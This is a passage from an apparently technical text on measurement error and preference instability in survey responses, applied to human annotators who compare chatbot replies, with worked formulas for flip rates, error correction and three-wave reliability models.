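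How much a person's remarks conflicted within one interview hardly predicted whether that person would switch answers. The teacher sounded certain both times. An annotator's confidence when answering may therefore be a weak predictor of whether the answer will last.

The theory also explains how one question affects answers to the next, which neither rival explains well. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman cite, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers asked beforehand whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, the figure rose to 73%.

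### Knowing which positions go together

For decades, studies comparing informed and uninformed people gave mixed results. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, argue that researchers had been measuring the wrong kind of knowledge. They propose that knowing which positions belong to which party makes people's answers more stable. They counted a respondent as having this knowledge on an issue if the respondent placed the parties or candidates correctly relative to each other in both survey waves.

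One study of American and British panels combined four economic questions into one scale, which should average out much of the error in any single question. Among people who placed the parties correctly on all four issues, scores in the two waves correlated at 0.82 on average, compared with 0.34 among those who placed them correctly on none. General political knowledge made a smaller difference. The same person was also about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on one side of an issue when they knew the parties' positions on it.

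This is evidence against vague questions as the main cause, because everyone was asked the same questions. But the correlations exaggerate the contrast. People who know the parties' positions also hold more extreme views, and a wider spread of views raises a correlation even if response error stays the same. In the earlier example of 100 annotators, reliability would fall from 0.75 to 0.33 if the variance of their latent preferences were 1 instead of 6. Freeder and colleagues therefore also measured how far people's answers moved on a seven-point scale, which is less affected by the spread of views. Answers moved 0.76 points on average, and knowing all four placements was associated with about 0.3 points less movement.

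The panels don't meet the condition of no material change, since some waves were four or five years apart. Freeder and colleagues conclude that the instability is in the opinions themselves, and that only 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many issues. That instability could mean that people had real opinions that changed several times, or that they never had an opinion. It is also unclear from the study whether knowledge makes people's views stable or whether people with firm views learn where the parties stand.

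### Repeating a question within one survey

Jenke and King avoided the problem of long intervals by asking the same question twice in one sitting. Respondents chose between two hypothetical political candidates described in a table, judged several other pairs, and then saw the first pair again, usually with the candidates' positions swapped. People's political views can hardly change in a few minutes, and hardly anyone drops out. The design comes from an earlier study with 9,472 respondents, none of whom mentioned seeing a repeated question. Jenke and King's supplementary appendix (2026) describes a direct check of memory with 106 people. Those who claimed to remember the candidates were no better at recalling their own choice than those who said they didn't.

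The researchers ran 59 surveys over three years, mostly on paid online platforms. In the 53 surveys with a reported flip rate, an average of 23.0% of answers changed when people were asked the same question again within minutes, and this rate varied little between surveys. If 23% of answers change within minutes, then finding that 23% have changed after three months is no evidence that anyone's values have changed.

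Jenke and King then tested the older explanations. In four experiments, they compared questions from a long-running American election survey with improved versions that, for example, had clearer labels or asked about one thing instead of two. The improved versions did not significantly change the flip rate. But each experiment had only 106 to 120 people. If 25% of people switch and about 55 people see each version, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 16 percentage points, so a useful improvement could easily have gone undetected.

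They also tested the idea that different considerations come to mind on each occasion. If so, putting the same prompt before the question both times should make the answers more alike. Five such prompts had almost no effect on the flip rate. This is weak evidence against Zaller and Feldman, because the prompts may not have worked the same way twice. In the appendix, a prompt about age moved the choice of candidate by 11.3 points the first time and by almost nothing the second, so it evidently did not put people in the same frame of mind both times.

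### Choosing by the odds

If neither missing opinions nor bad questions explain the switching, Jenke and King attribute it to "intrinsic human stochasticity", meaning chance variation in the person being measured. They compare it to scanning a patient twice. Even a perfect scanner would produce two different images, because the heart beats and the lungs move. This variation is still response error, but better questions would not remove it.

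Their main evidence comes from eight studies of how people choose when their beliefs are held fixed. In the first, respondents voted in an election for four offices. They learned only that, for each office, candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country. Anyone who wants the best result should vote for A all four times, but 45% of respondents split their votes. Across the eight studies, the figure ranged from 45% to 66% and averaged 50.5%.

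In one version of this behaviour, which psychologists call probability matching, people who think an option has a 70% chance of being right choose it about 70% of the time. Always choosing the better option would be right 70% of the time, while matching is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Yet psychologists have observed matching in thousands of people, and in pigeons, fish and bees.

If everyone in the first study matched, 0.75⁴ + 0.25⁴, or 32%, would give all four votes to one candidate, and the other 68% would split their votes. The study found that 45% split, which is what we would expect if about two thirds of people matched and the rest always chose A. If two thirds of people matched at three to one on a single repeated question, the flip rate would be 25%, close to the usual figure. That may be a coincidence, because nobody knows what odds people have in mind when they answer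 ordinary questions.

The details in the appendix make the evidence less direct than it looks. In five of the eight studies, people cast four votes in a row, knowing there would be four. In another, they divided ten votes between two candidates, with no stated odds. A person might spread votes on purpose, as an investor spreads money. This is a poor strategy here, but someone using it would split the votes the same way if asked again, so the split would not be due to chance.

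Only two studies repeated a single choice with other questions in between. In one, the favoured candidate had a nine in ten chance of being better. If people matched their choices to those odds, 18% would switch between the favoured candidate and the other one, but at least 45% did. This may be because the researchers swapped which candidate was favoured the second time, so anyone who missed the swap and stuck with candidate A would count as inconsistent. The eight studies show convincingly that many people don't pick the best option every time, even when they know which it is. They are weaker evidence that the same person, facing the same choice, decides partly at random.

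### Attention, gaze and worry

Haste causes some of the chance variation in people's answers, though careful reading does not bring the rate of switching near zero. People who spent only two seconds on a candidate question switched about half the time, as they would if they answered at random. The rate fell quickly among people who took longer, and levelled off at 22% after about ten seconds. An experiment with random time limits produced a similar drop, from about 50% with two seconds to 26% with six.

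Jenke and King also used webcams to follow the gaze of 609 people as they read the same question twice. They compared each person's two gaze paths using the Fréchet distance, which is the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other if both could stop but not turn back. It averaged 653 pixels. To measure the webcam tracker's own error, they filmed someone answering and ran the video through the tracker twice, which gave a distance of 258 pixels. So at least 60% of the difference came from the people. Those whose gaze paths differed more were more likely to switch answers, but the study does not show that looking differently caused the switch.

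Preoccupied people also answered less consistently. Just before the questions, respondents said how preoccupied they were with thoughts about their partner, job, health, money and so on. About a third were fairly or very preoccupied. The flip rate was 21% among people who were not preoccupied at all and 13 points higher among the very preoccupied, who also spent nearly five seconds less on the question. Respondents who said their minds had wandered were less consistent too, but every attempt to increase or reduce mind-wandering failed, so the causal link remains untested.

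These results make it hard to separate variability in the person from flaws in the question. In a comparison of eleven questions, the flip rate rose with the time people needed to answer, from almost zero for the respondent's gender to 53% for a long question about environmental regulation. The 53% is partly due to that question's seven answer options, since someone picking among seven at random would switch 86% of the time. Jenke and King classify complexity as human variability because it makes the mind work harder, but they also advise researchers to write simpler questions. Achen could reasonably have called complexity a flaw in the question.

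Jenke and King's conclusion is partly supported. People changed more than 20% of their answers when questions were repeated within minutes, which rules out changed values as the explanation. Slow readers still changed 22%, so carelessness cannot fully explain it either. Random variation within each person is the most plausible explanation for much of the rest. The evidence against vague questions as the cause comes from small experiments, and the evidence against a lack of opinions comes mostly from other people's research, such as the many consistent findings of attitude surveys. Zaller and Feldman's theory mainly describes one way this random variation could arise, rather than a competing explanation, and Jenke and King allow for that.

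### A weak preference or none

The flip rate, the share of people who change their answer when asked again, cannot by itself distinguish people with weak preferences from people with none. A flip rate of 23% would result if 46% of people chose at random between A and B and the other 54% never changed their answer. It would also result if everybody had a real preference, half for A and half for B, and chose the option they preferred 87% of the time. Asking a third time does not help, because in both cases 65.5% of people would give the same answer all three times. Asking a fourth time helps only slightly, because 59.8% would give the same answer all four times in the first case and 56.6% in the second.

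Weak preferences are also hard to detect from the flip rate, which hardly changes near the middle of the table above. An annotator who chooses A 60% of the time switches answers 48% of the time, compared with 50% for an annotator with no preference. Telling those two rates apart would take about 2,500 repeated pairs of answers. Detecting the preference by counting how often the annotator chooses A would take about 100 answers, because the count keeps the direction of each choice, which the flip rate discards.

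A person who really does choose each reply half the time may still have an opinion. Marta might think the two replies are equally good, or she might be torn between two things she cares about deeply. Conversely, someone with no opinion can look perfectly stable because of a habit such as picking the longer reply.

Varying the options can help researchers tell a weak preference from no opinion. If Marta has a weak preference, she should switch less often when researchers make one reply clearly worse by her own standards. If she has no opinion, the change should make little difference. Jenke and King found that people switched less when the candidates had less in common, which suggests that many of them had real preferences. About 20% still switched when the candidates differed on all six listed attributes. Jenke and King attribute this to chance, unrelated to how close the choice is. But two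 candidates who differ on everything can still be hard to choose between if a person prefers one candidate's party and the other's character.

### From candidates to values

Most of Jenke and King's evidence comes from choices between invented politicians. In a talk on the same research, King (2026) showed an example that lists 13 attributes for each candidate, from age and party to positions on abortion and the budget deficit. As in Marta's task, a paid person at a screen weighs many features at once, in a case that has no consequences for them, so haste, worry and chance probably affect her answers too. In a survey of 237 people about when abortion should be legal, preoccupied respondents switched answers more often on all four repeated questions.

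The flip rate itself is less likely to carry over. In Freeder and colleagues' panels, even people who didn't know the parties' positions held moderately stable views on abortion. In the study *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, people repeatedly decided who should receive a kidney and changed 10% to 18% of their answers on controversial cases. Convictions may keep moral answers steadier than choices between unfamiliar political candidates. But no party tells Marta which chatbot reply fits her other views, so she lacks one of the things that seem to keep political opinions stable.

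Annotators may also remember a story about a father who refuses to give up his car keys more easily than a table of 13 attributes. If they recognise a repeated case and stick to their first answer, a flip rate from a single session will be too low.

Ghafouri and colleagues apply Converse's idea to AI training and argue that people often give answers without holding genuine opinions, especially on the value judgments that matter most for alignment. Unstable answers are common enough to worry about, and Keswani and colleagues found that simple AI models predicted people's moral choices less well when those choices were less stable. But we would also expect unstable answers from annotators who care about both safety and independence and have to choose one reply. Flip rates ranged from almost zero to 53% across Jenke and King's eleven questions, so a developer cannot assume that 23% is the normal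 rate for chatbot replies.

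## Repeating comparisons within and between sessions

A developer can estimate how often annotators' preferences change by asking about a pair twice in one session and again in a later one. Suppose Marta and 999 other annotators judge the two replies about the father on a Monday morning, again an hour later among many other pairs, and once more after three months. Hardly anyone's values change within an hour, so the answers that flip on Monday mostly reflect error. If more answers flip over three months than over an hour, the excess is evidence that some annotators' values changed.

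### From flip rates to a rate of change

Treat each annotator as truly preferring either A or B, and let $e$ be the probability that an answer doesn't match the true preference. Two answers from the same session differ if exactly one of them is an error, so the within-session flip rate follows the earlier formula for chance switching, with $e$ in place of $p$:

$$f = 2e(1-e), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2f}}{2}.$$

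Now let $c$ be the share of annotators whose true preference is different in the later session. Those whose preference is the same flip at the rate $f$, just as they did on Monday. For those whose preference has changed, two correct answers differ, and so do two wrong ones. They give the same answer twice only if exactly one answer is an error, so they flip at the rate $1-f$. The between-session flip rate is therefore

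$$F = (1-c)f + c(1-f) = f + c(1-2f), \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{F-f}{1-2f}.$$

Suppose 14% of answers flip within the session and 20% flip over three months. The error rate is (1 − √0.72)/2, or about 7.6%, and the rate of true change is 0.06/0.72, or about 8.3%. The rate of true change is higher than the six-point difference between the flip rates because errors hide some real changes. For example, if someone who first chose A now prefers B but clicks A by mistake, the two answers match.

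In this example, about 83 of the 1,000 annotators have changed their preference, and 72 of them flip. Another 128 flips come from the 917 who haven't changed. So only 36% of the annotators who flip over three months have really changed. The method can estimate how many people changed, but it is poor at identifying them.

Asking twice in the later session as well makes it easier to identify the annotators whose preferences really changed. About 70 of the 1,000 annotators would choose one reply both times on Monday and the other reply both times three months later. About 61 of those 70, or 87%, would have really changed.

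### What can bias the estimate

The method requires the same three conditions as any flip rate, except that it allows real change between sessions, because it measures that change. It also makes assumptions about the errors.

The formula assumes that errors within a session are independent. A temporary shift breaks this assumption because it affects both of Monday's answers in the same way. It causes flips between sessions but not within them, so $c$ comes out too high. Suppose nobody's preference really changes, but in each session a passing mood reverses the preferences of a new random 4% of annotators. The formula then gives a change rate of 2 × 0.04 × 0.96, or 7.7%, almost as high as in the example above. A high $c$ means that something differed between the sessions, but only further waves can show whether the difference lasts.

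Memory has a similar effect. Suppose the true within-session flip rate is 14% and no preferences change, but one annotator in four remembers the first answer and repeats it an hour later. The observed rate drops to 10.5%, and the formula gives a change rate of 4.4% instead of zero. If annotators still remember their answers three months later, $F$ drops too, which lowers the estimate.

Other failures make $c$ too low. If people change their minds during the session, for example because judging other pairs makes them think, the formula counts those flips as error. A habit of clicking on the left also makes $c$ too low if the replies swap sides within the session, but it makes $c$ too high if they swap only between sessions. Researchers should therefore swap sides equally often in repeats within and between sessions.

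The formula uses a single error rate, but error rates differ between people and between pairs. Because $F$ is linear in $f$ for a given $c$, average flip rates still give the right $c$ if error-prone people and pairs change no more often than others. But close calls probably produce both more errors and more real changes. Suppose half the pairs are clear, with a within-session flip rate of 4% and a change rate of 2%, and the other half are close, with rates of 24% and 14%. The average change rate is 8%, but the pooled flip rates give only 6.3%. Calculating $c$ separately for clear and close pairs avoids this underestimate.

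The pairs that researchers repeat within a session must also be similar to those they repeat later. If the within-session pairs are easier, $f$ is too low and $c$ too high, and harder pairs have the opposite effect. Using the same pairs for both is safest. The error rate must also be the same in both sessions. If it rises, $c$ is too high, and if it falls because annotators have had practice, $c$ is too low.

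### True-and-error models of risky choice

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum and his colleagues have used the same idea for years to study how people choose between gambles. In their true-and-error models, a person truly prefers one option at any given time but sometimes gives the wrong answer, for instance by misreading the problem or pressing the wrong button. If a person prefers A in a share $p$ of sessions and sees the same choice twice in each session, the possible pairs of answers have these probabilities:

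$$P(AA) = p(1-e)^2 + (1-p)e^2, \qquad P(BB) = pe^2 + (1-p)(1-e)^2,$$
$$P(AB) = P(BA) = e(1-e).$$

We can estimate the error rate from the mixed pairs, and then $p$ from the matching pairs. The model also makes the testable prediction that A followed by B should be as common as B followed by A.

*Separating response variability from structural inconsistency to test models* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) illustrates the method with two imaginary people, Jane and Joe. In each of 20 blocks of questions, they both face two versions of a choice between a better and a worse gamble. Jane picks the worse gamble 33% of the time and Joe 30% of the time, so Jane seems slightly less sensible.

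But Jane's two answers disagree in 9 of the 20 blocks, which implies an error rate of 34%. Someone who always preferred the better gamble but made errors at that rate would pick the worse one both times in about 2.3 of the 20 blocks. Jane does so in 2 blocks, so her choices fit a constant preference for the better gamble.

Joe's answers disagree in only 4 blocks, which implies an error rate of 11%. At that rate, he should almost never pick the worse gamble twice in the same block by accident, but he does so in 4 other blocks. The model estimates that he truly preferred the worse gamble in 24% of blocks.

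Birnbaum and Bahra then tested 102 students in two sessions a week apart. One gamble was an urn with 90 tickets worth \$96, 5 worth \$14 and 5 worth \$12. The other had 85 tickets worth \$96, 5 worth \$90 and 10 worth \$12. The first is better because it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount, but the \$90 tickets make the second look attractive. The median student had an error rate of 17% and truly preferred the worse gamble in 88% of blocks. A "true" preference in these models is one that recurs within a block, so it can still be a mistake that the person would take back after an explanation.

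The model fitted poorly for 7 of the 102 students. One of them chose the worse gamble 20 times out of 21 in one version of the problem and only 3 times in the other. Birnbaum and Bahra suggest that the two versions may not have been equivalent, which would break the assumption of similar items.

A later experiment had enough repeats to compare each person's flips within and between sessions. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, asked 24 students to choose between gambles whose payoffs depended on whether they drew a red, white or blue marble. For example, one gamble paid \$15 for two of the colours and \$3 for the third, while another paid \$10 whatever the colour. Twelve such choices appeared twice in each of 30 sessions, with the gambles in swapped positions. Birnbaum left out two students who seemed to be answering at random.

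The other 22 reversed 13.5% of their choices within a session and 18.1% between sessions. The formulas above give an error rate of about 7.3% and a change rate of about 6.3%. The difference between the two reversal rates is unlikely to be due to chance. It also counts against the simplest random utility model, which assumes that a person's values stay fixed and so predicts equal reversal rates.

Of the 22 students, 21 also reversed more choices when more sessions lay between the two answers, and for 15 of them the pattern was too strong to be chance. Gradually changing preferences would produce this pattern, but independent errors would not, because they would not depend on the gap. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, had already proposed a model in which preferences drift over time and random errors affect the answers.

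All 30 sessions took place within two hours, so the students' values are unlikely to have changed, but at least one student seems to have found a new strategy. In the first 21 sessions, this student gave matching answers to between 7 and 11 of the 12 repeated choices. In the last eight, the answers matched every time and fitted the simple rule of taking the gamble that pays more for most of the colours. An annotator who settles on a shortcut would produce the same kind of change.

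Birnbaum and Bahra acknowledge that preferences may also change within a block, contrary to their model. Birnbaum and Quan (2020), in *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)*, simulated data from 57 models, some of which broke the assumptions. According to Birnbaum, the method still correctly detected whether the simulated preferences were circular. This result is less reassuring for estimates of $c$ than for research on circular preferences, because a change within a session directly raises $f$.

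### Correcting a percentage for error

*Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026), from which Jenke and King took their repeated-question design, includes a survey with a longer interval. Volunteers chose between proposed housing developments, then saw the same eight pairs again in that session and once more two weeks later. They gave the same answer 88% of the time within the session and 79% after two weeks (reported in the appendices). With $f$ = 12% and $F$ = 21%, the error rate is 6.4% and the change rate is 11.8%.

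It is hard to believe that almost one in eight of these judgments changed permanently in two weeks. Temporary shifts probably account for some of them, and some volunteers may have remembered their earlier answers within the session, which would make $c$ too high. But the within-session flip rate of 12% comes from 885 people, and the between-session rate comes from only 361. If the less consistent people dropped out, those who returned had a within-session rate below 12%, and $c$ is too low.

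Clayton and colleagues were mainly interested in a different problem, which is that errors distort the percentages researchers report. Suppose a share $s$ of people truly prefer A. The share who choose A consists of those who prefer A and answer correctly, plus those who prefer B and answer wrongly:

$$q = s(1-e) + (1-s)e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{q-e}{1-2e}.$$

Random errors pull the observed share towards 50% instead of cancelling out. If more people prefer A than B, more people can switch by mistake from A to B than from B to A. Random errors also shrink measured effects. With an error rate of 15%, a true difference of 10 points between two versions of a question would appear as 7 points.

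To measure the errors, Clayton and colleagues repeated eight published studies with new participants. The studies used conjoint experiments, in which people choose between two options described by randomly drawn attributes, and covered topics such as immigration, climate agreements and political candidates. Each of the 3,289 participants took part in two studies, making five choices in each and then seeing the first pair again with the sides swapped. People chose the same option between 73.0% and 80.7% of the time, depending on the study. The average of 77% implies an error rate of about 13%.

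The correction matters most when groups differ in how reliably they answer, because groups that seem to agree can then have different preferences. In another of their surveys, people chose between news articles. In one sample, those aged 18 to 24 gave the same answer to a repeated question 66% of the time, and those aged 55 or over did so 86% of the time. These figures imply error rates of 22% and 7.6%. If 60% of each group chose the same article, the corrected shares would be 68% for the younger group and 62% for the older one.

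Across the eight repeated studies, the correction increased about 82% of the differences between groups, reduced 12% and reversed 5%. In one case, Republicans appeared more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who worked as house cleaners, but after the correction Democrats were more opposed.

The correction assumes that people who prefer A make errors as often as people who prefer B. Clayton and colleagues estimate a single error rate for each study or group, because they found no clear evidence that the rate depended on the pair of options. In the survey about news articles, they measured the agreement rate for 48 pairs in two separate samples. The two sets of rates correlated at only 0.23, which could be chance, whereas the rates for different types of people correlated at 0.85. But one sample had only about 50 people per pair, so they could have missed moderate differences between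 pairs.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will reverse their choices more often when two options are close in value, so one error rate may not fit every pair of chatbot replies. The type of question also matters. Clayton and colleagues found that people repeated 79.5% of their choices between candidates, but between 86.7% and 97.4% of their answers to plain questions about party and policy.

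They also give a way to estimate the error rate when a study contains no repeats. They calculate how often a person's answers to two different pairs agree when the pairs differ from each other on seven attributes, six, five and so on. They then extend the trend to pairs that don't differ from each other at all. In all eight studies, the estimate was close to the error rate they found by repeating a question. This would be hard to do with chatbot replies, which don't differ by a countable number of attributes.

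Whether to use the correction depends on why answers flip. If Marta's preference fluctuates from moment to moment and she always reports it accurately, her answers contain no mistakes to correct. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that their method would be wrong in that case, but they consider that case unlikely when the stakes are low and the choices difficult. A developer can use the correction to estimate how many people usually prefer A, but should use the uncorrected share to predict the next click, because that click will contain error too.

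Their evidence that people don't notice the repeat is also weaker than it sounds. They report asking only 134 people about their answer to a repeated question, and they asked those people how they had reached it, not whether they had seen the pair before.

### When rising error looks like a change of opinion

Suppose 62% of annotators truly prefer A, and nobody changes their preference between two waves. In the first wave the error rate is 7.6%, so the share who choose A is 0.62 × 0.924 + 0.38 × 0.076, or about 60%. In the second wave the annotators work faster, and their error rate rises to 15%. The share who choose A is then 0.62 × 0.85 + 0.38 × 0.15, or about 58%, so support for A seems to have fallen by about two points.

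The same rise in error has different effects on other questions:

| True share preferring A | Observed share at 7.6% error | Observed share at 15% error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 78% |
| 62% | 60% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 33% | 36% |

The largest false change is on the question where people agree most, so a developer might conclude that a consensus is breaking down when annotators are only getting careless. One warning sign is that every share moves towards 50%, so that popular replies lose support and unpopular ones gain it. A real change of opinion could also look like this, but that would be unlikely across many unrelated topics.

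Repeating pairs within each wave is a more direct check. In this example, the within-session flip rate would rise from 14% in the first wave to 25.5% in the second. If the developer corrects each wave with its own error rate, both shares are 62%. Correcting both waves with the first wave's error rate would leave a false drop from 62% to 60%.

Rising error also distorts the estimate of how many people changed. In the same example, 20.3% of answers would flip between the waves. A developer who had measured the within-session rate only in the first wave would calculate a change rate of 8.8%, although the true rate is zero. With within-session flip rates $f_1$ and $f_2$ from both waves, the formula becomes

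$$c = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1-2F}{\sqrt{(1-2f_1)(1-2f_2)}}\right).$$

This gives zero here, and it reduces to the earlier formula when the two rates are equal.

A constant share doesn't prove that opinions are constant either. If 42 of the 1,000 annotators move from A to B and 42 others move from B to A, support for A stays the same. The share shows only net movement, while $c$ counts everyone who moved in either direction.

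Neither the corrected share nor $c$ shows whether people's preferences have become weaker. Suppose Marta used to choose A 90% of the time and now chooses it 60%. She still prefers A, so the formula treats the difference as a rise in error and gives a change rate of zero. But she may now care more about the father's independence, just not enough to choose B most of the time.

A developer who sees the within-session flip rate rise should check which pairs account for the increase. Carelessness should produce more flips on every topic, including easy pairs that have nothing to do with independence. If Marta has become torn between safety and independence, her flips should increase mainly on pairs where the two conflict.

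## Estimating reliability and true change from three or more waves

A change rate estimated from two sessions reflects both passing moods and lasting changes of preference. A third session can separate them. Suppose Marta and the other annotators rate the two replies about the father on the scale from −10 to +10 in January, April and July. In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed how to estimate reliability and stability from the three correlations between such ratings.

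### One correlation and two unknowns

Suppose the January and April ratings correlate at 0.60. If reliability is the same in both waves, this correlation is the product of reliability, $\rho$, and the stability of the latent preferences, $s_{12}$:

$$r_{12} = \rho\, s_{12}.$$

The correlation between two waves gives one equation with two unknowns, reliability and stability, so many combinations of the two fit it. A larger sample would make the correlation more precise but would not narrow down the combinations. Smith and Stephenson, in *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments on the 1972, 1973, 1974, and 1978 General Social Surveys*, call this the fundamental problem of asking people the same question twice.

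Researchers who report a test-retest correlation as a question's reliability assume, often without saying so, that stability is 1. If people's relative positions shifted between the two waves, the correlation understates reliability.

### Heise's three-wave solution

Response error lowers the correlation between any two waves by the same factor, whether they are three months apart or six. Real change adds up, so it lowers the correlation between January and July more than that between January and April. Heise's method uses this difference to separate real change from response error.

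Valera (1991), in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, sets out the derivation. It rests on three assumptions:

1. Reliability is the same in every wave.
2. The errors in different waves are unrelated to each other and to the latent preferences.
3. A person's latent preference in July depends on the one in April plus new influences. The January preference matters only through its effect on April's. Statisticians call this a first-order process.

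By the third assumption, the stability from January to July is the product of the stabilities over the two shorter intervals. The three correlations are therefore

$$r_{12} = \rho\, s_{12}, \qquad r_{23} = \rho\, s_{23}, \qquad r_{13} = \rho\, s_{12}\, s_{23}.$$

There are now three equations and three unknowns. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third removes both stabilities, and dividing the third by the second removes the reliability:

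$$\rho = \frac{r_{12}\, r_{23}}{r_{13}}, \qquad s_{12} = \frac{r_{13}}{r_{23}}, \qquad s_{23} = \frac{r_{13}}{r_{12}}.$$

Consider two groups of annotators. In both, the ratings correlate at 0.60 from January to April and again from April to July, so a developer with only two waves could not tell the groups apart. The groups differ in the correlation between January and July:

| January–July correlation | Reliability | Stability between adjacent waves |
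|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.60 = 0.60 | 0.60 / 0.60 = 1 |
| 0.45 | 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.45 = 0.80 | 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75 |

In the first group, the correlation stays the same after another three months, so error explains all of the inconsistency. The second group answers more reliably, but its members' preferences keep changing relative to one another.

In Converse's panel of American voters, as in the first group, the correlations did not weaken over the longer interval. Heise's formulas would give such data a low reliability and a stability near 1. That result fits Achen's explanation (vague questions) and Converse's (respondents with no real attitude) equally well. Freeder and colleagues avoided three-wave models partly because these models treat random variation from any source as measurement error.

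Valera applied the method to 74 adults who took a knowledge test before a three-day course on family planning, immediately after it, and six months later. Scores correlated at 0.59 between the first and second tests, 0.50 between the second and third, and 0.30 between the first and third, so the estimated reliability is 0.59 × 0.50 / 0.30, or 0.98. On this estimate, nearly all the change in people's relative scores was real change rather than error from a poor test, as one might expect if some people learned more than others and some later forgot. But a reliability of 0.98 is hard to believe for a short multiple-choice test, and with 74 people the estimate could easily be far off.

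### The assumption of equal error variance

Heise's first assumption fails if the annotators' opinions about elderly drivers become more polarised, because a wider spread of latent preferences raises reliability even if response error stays the same. In 1970 Wiley and Wiley therefore assumed instead that error variance is the same in every wave, and allowed reliability to differ.

Their method uses variances and covariances in place of correlations, because a correlation discards the information about how widely the answers spread. Write $V_t$ for the variance of the ratings in wave $t$ and $C_{12}$, $C_{23}$ and $C_{13}$ for the covariances between waves. The variance of the latent preferences in the middle wave is $C_{12}C_{23}/C_{13}$, and whatever remains of that wave's variance is error:

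$$V_e = V_2 - \frac{C_{12}\,C_{23}}{C_{13}}, \qquad \rho_t = 1 - \frac{V_e}{V_t}.$$

Suppose the annotators' ratings have variances of 8, 10 and 12 in January, April and July, and the covariances are $C_{12}$ = 6, $C_{23}$ = 8 and $C_{13}$ = 6. The latent variance in April is 6 × 8 / 6 = 8, so the error variance is 10 − 8 = 2. With that error variance in all three waves, reliability rises from 0.75 in January to 0.80 in April and 0.83 in July, although the annotators are no more careful. Heise's formula gives 0.80 for all three waves.

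Both methods estimate the middle wave's reliability as $C_{12}C_{23}/(C_{13}V_2)$. They disagree about the first and last waves only if the variance of the answers changes between waves. In Valera's knowledge test, Wiley and Wiley's method gave reliabilities of 0.979, 0.983 and 0.958, so the choice of method made little difference.

Both assumptions can fail for annotators. Wiley and Wiley's assumption of equal error variance fails if people hurry more in later waves, and Heise's assumption of equal reliability fails if opinions spread out or converge. With four or more waves, a developer can relax Wiley and Wiley's assumption by setting the error variance equal in only the first and last waves and estimating it freely in the waves between.

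### When the estimates go wrong

**Related errors.** Annotators who remember their last answer may repeat it, including any mistake. Suppose reliability is 0.60 and stability 0.90, so adjacent waves should correlate at 0.54 and the outer two at 0.486. Now suppose memory adds 0.04 to each adjacent correlation but nothing to the outer one, because it has faded after six months. Heise's formulas then overestimate reliability at 0.69 and underestimate stability at 0.84.

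Cernat, Lugtig and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing and relaxing assumptions in quasi-simplex models*, found the same pattern in real data. ("Quasi-simplex" is the technical name for this family of models.) They fitted the standard model to five-wave stretches of the British Household Panel Survey, on subjects such as working hours and health, then relaxed its assumptions one at a time, for example by letting errors in neighbouring waves be related. Most of the assumptions held up, but in 4 of the 22 cases they examined, an assumption failed in a way that changed the results. This is fairly reassuring for a household survey with a year between interviews, but less so for annotators who see a memorable story again after a few weeks, because they are more likely to recall their earlier answers. Letting errors be related normally takes at least four waves, because three waves provide no spare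 information to estimate the relation.

**Small samples.** Heise's formula for reliability divides by $r_{13}$, which is usually the smallest of the three correlations, so a small error in it has a large effect. In the group with correlations of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.45, the standard error of $r_{13}$ is about 0.08 with 100 annotators. If $r_{13}$ were estimated one standard error too low, at 0.37, the estimated reliability would be 0.97 instead of 0.80. If it were one standard error too high, the estimated reliability would be 0.68. With 1,000 annotators, the corresponding estimates would be 0.85 and 0.76.

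*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* (Coenders, Saris and colleagues, 1999) used real and simulated data to show that these estimates can be very uncertain, especially when stability is low. For example, if reliability is 0.80 and stability is 0.40, the correlation between the first and third waves should be 0.128, with a standard error of nearly 0.10 for 100 people. Raising or lowering that correlation by one standard error changes the estimated reliability to 0.45 or 3.4, and a reliability above 1 is impossible.

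Wiley and Wiley's method can produce impossible estimates. Valera also analysed a test of environmental attitudes that 30 school pupils took three times. On one of its two scales, the method gave a stability of 1.17 between the first two waves, although a correlation cannot exceed 1, and a variance of −1.49 for the new influences on the second wave, although a variance cannot be negative. A developer who gets such estimates can conclude that the sample is too small or an assumption is wrong, but cannot tell from them which is the case.

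**Change that is not first-order.** People sometimes change their minds and then change back. Suppose reliability is 0.80 and adjacent stability 0.75, as before, but some annotators return in July to their January views. The latent preferences in those two months correlate at 0.65, rather than the 0.56 a first-order process would give. The outer correlation between ratings becomes 0.52, and the formulas give a reliability of 0.69 and a stability of 0.87. The developer would underestimate both how reliable the answers were and how much preferences had changed between waves. Coenders and colleagues found that even minor departures from a first-order process can badly bias the reliability estimate.

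A fourth wave allows a partial check of whether the process is first-order. If it is, the correlation between the first and fourth waves should equal $r_{13}r_{24}/r_{23}$. In the group with adjacent correlations of 0.60, a steady first-order process would give correlations of 0.60 over one interval, 0.45 over two and 0.34 over three. If the correlation instead levelled off at 0.45, a model with a fixed personal baseline would fit better.

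Data can pass this check and still give misleading estimates. In *Problems in Estimating Measurement Error From Panel Data*, Hargens, Reskin and Allison (1976) used the *Science Citation Index* to count the articles that 240 chemists published in each of four years. The four-wave model fitted very well and gave a reliability of about 0.64 and a stability of 0.95. These estimates would mean that clerical errors in the index caused more than a third of the variation in the counts, and that chemists' relative output was almost constant from year to year, but Hargens and colleagues believed neither conclusion.

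For one of the years, they therefore counted the articles again in a separate index, *Chemical Abstracts*. Adding the second count to the original model gave a very poor fit. They got an acceptable fit from a model in which each chemist has a slowly changing propensity to publish and the true number of articles varies around it from year to year. The original model had treated this variation as counting error. With the new model, the reliability of the counts was 0.94, and the true counts in successive years correlated at about 0.64.

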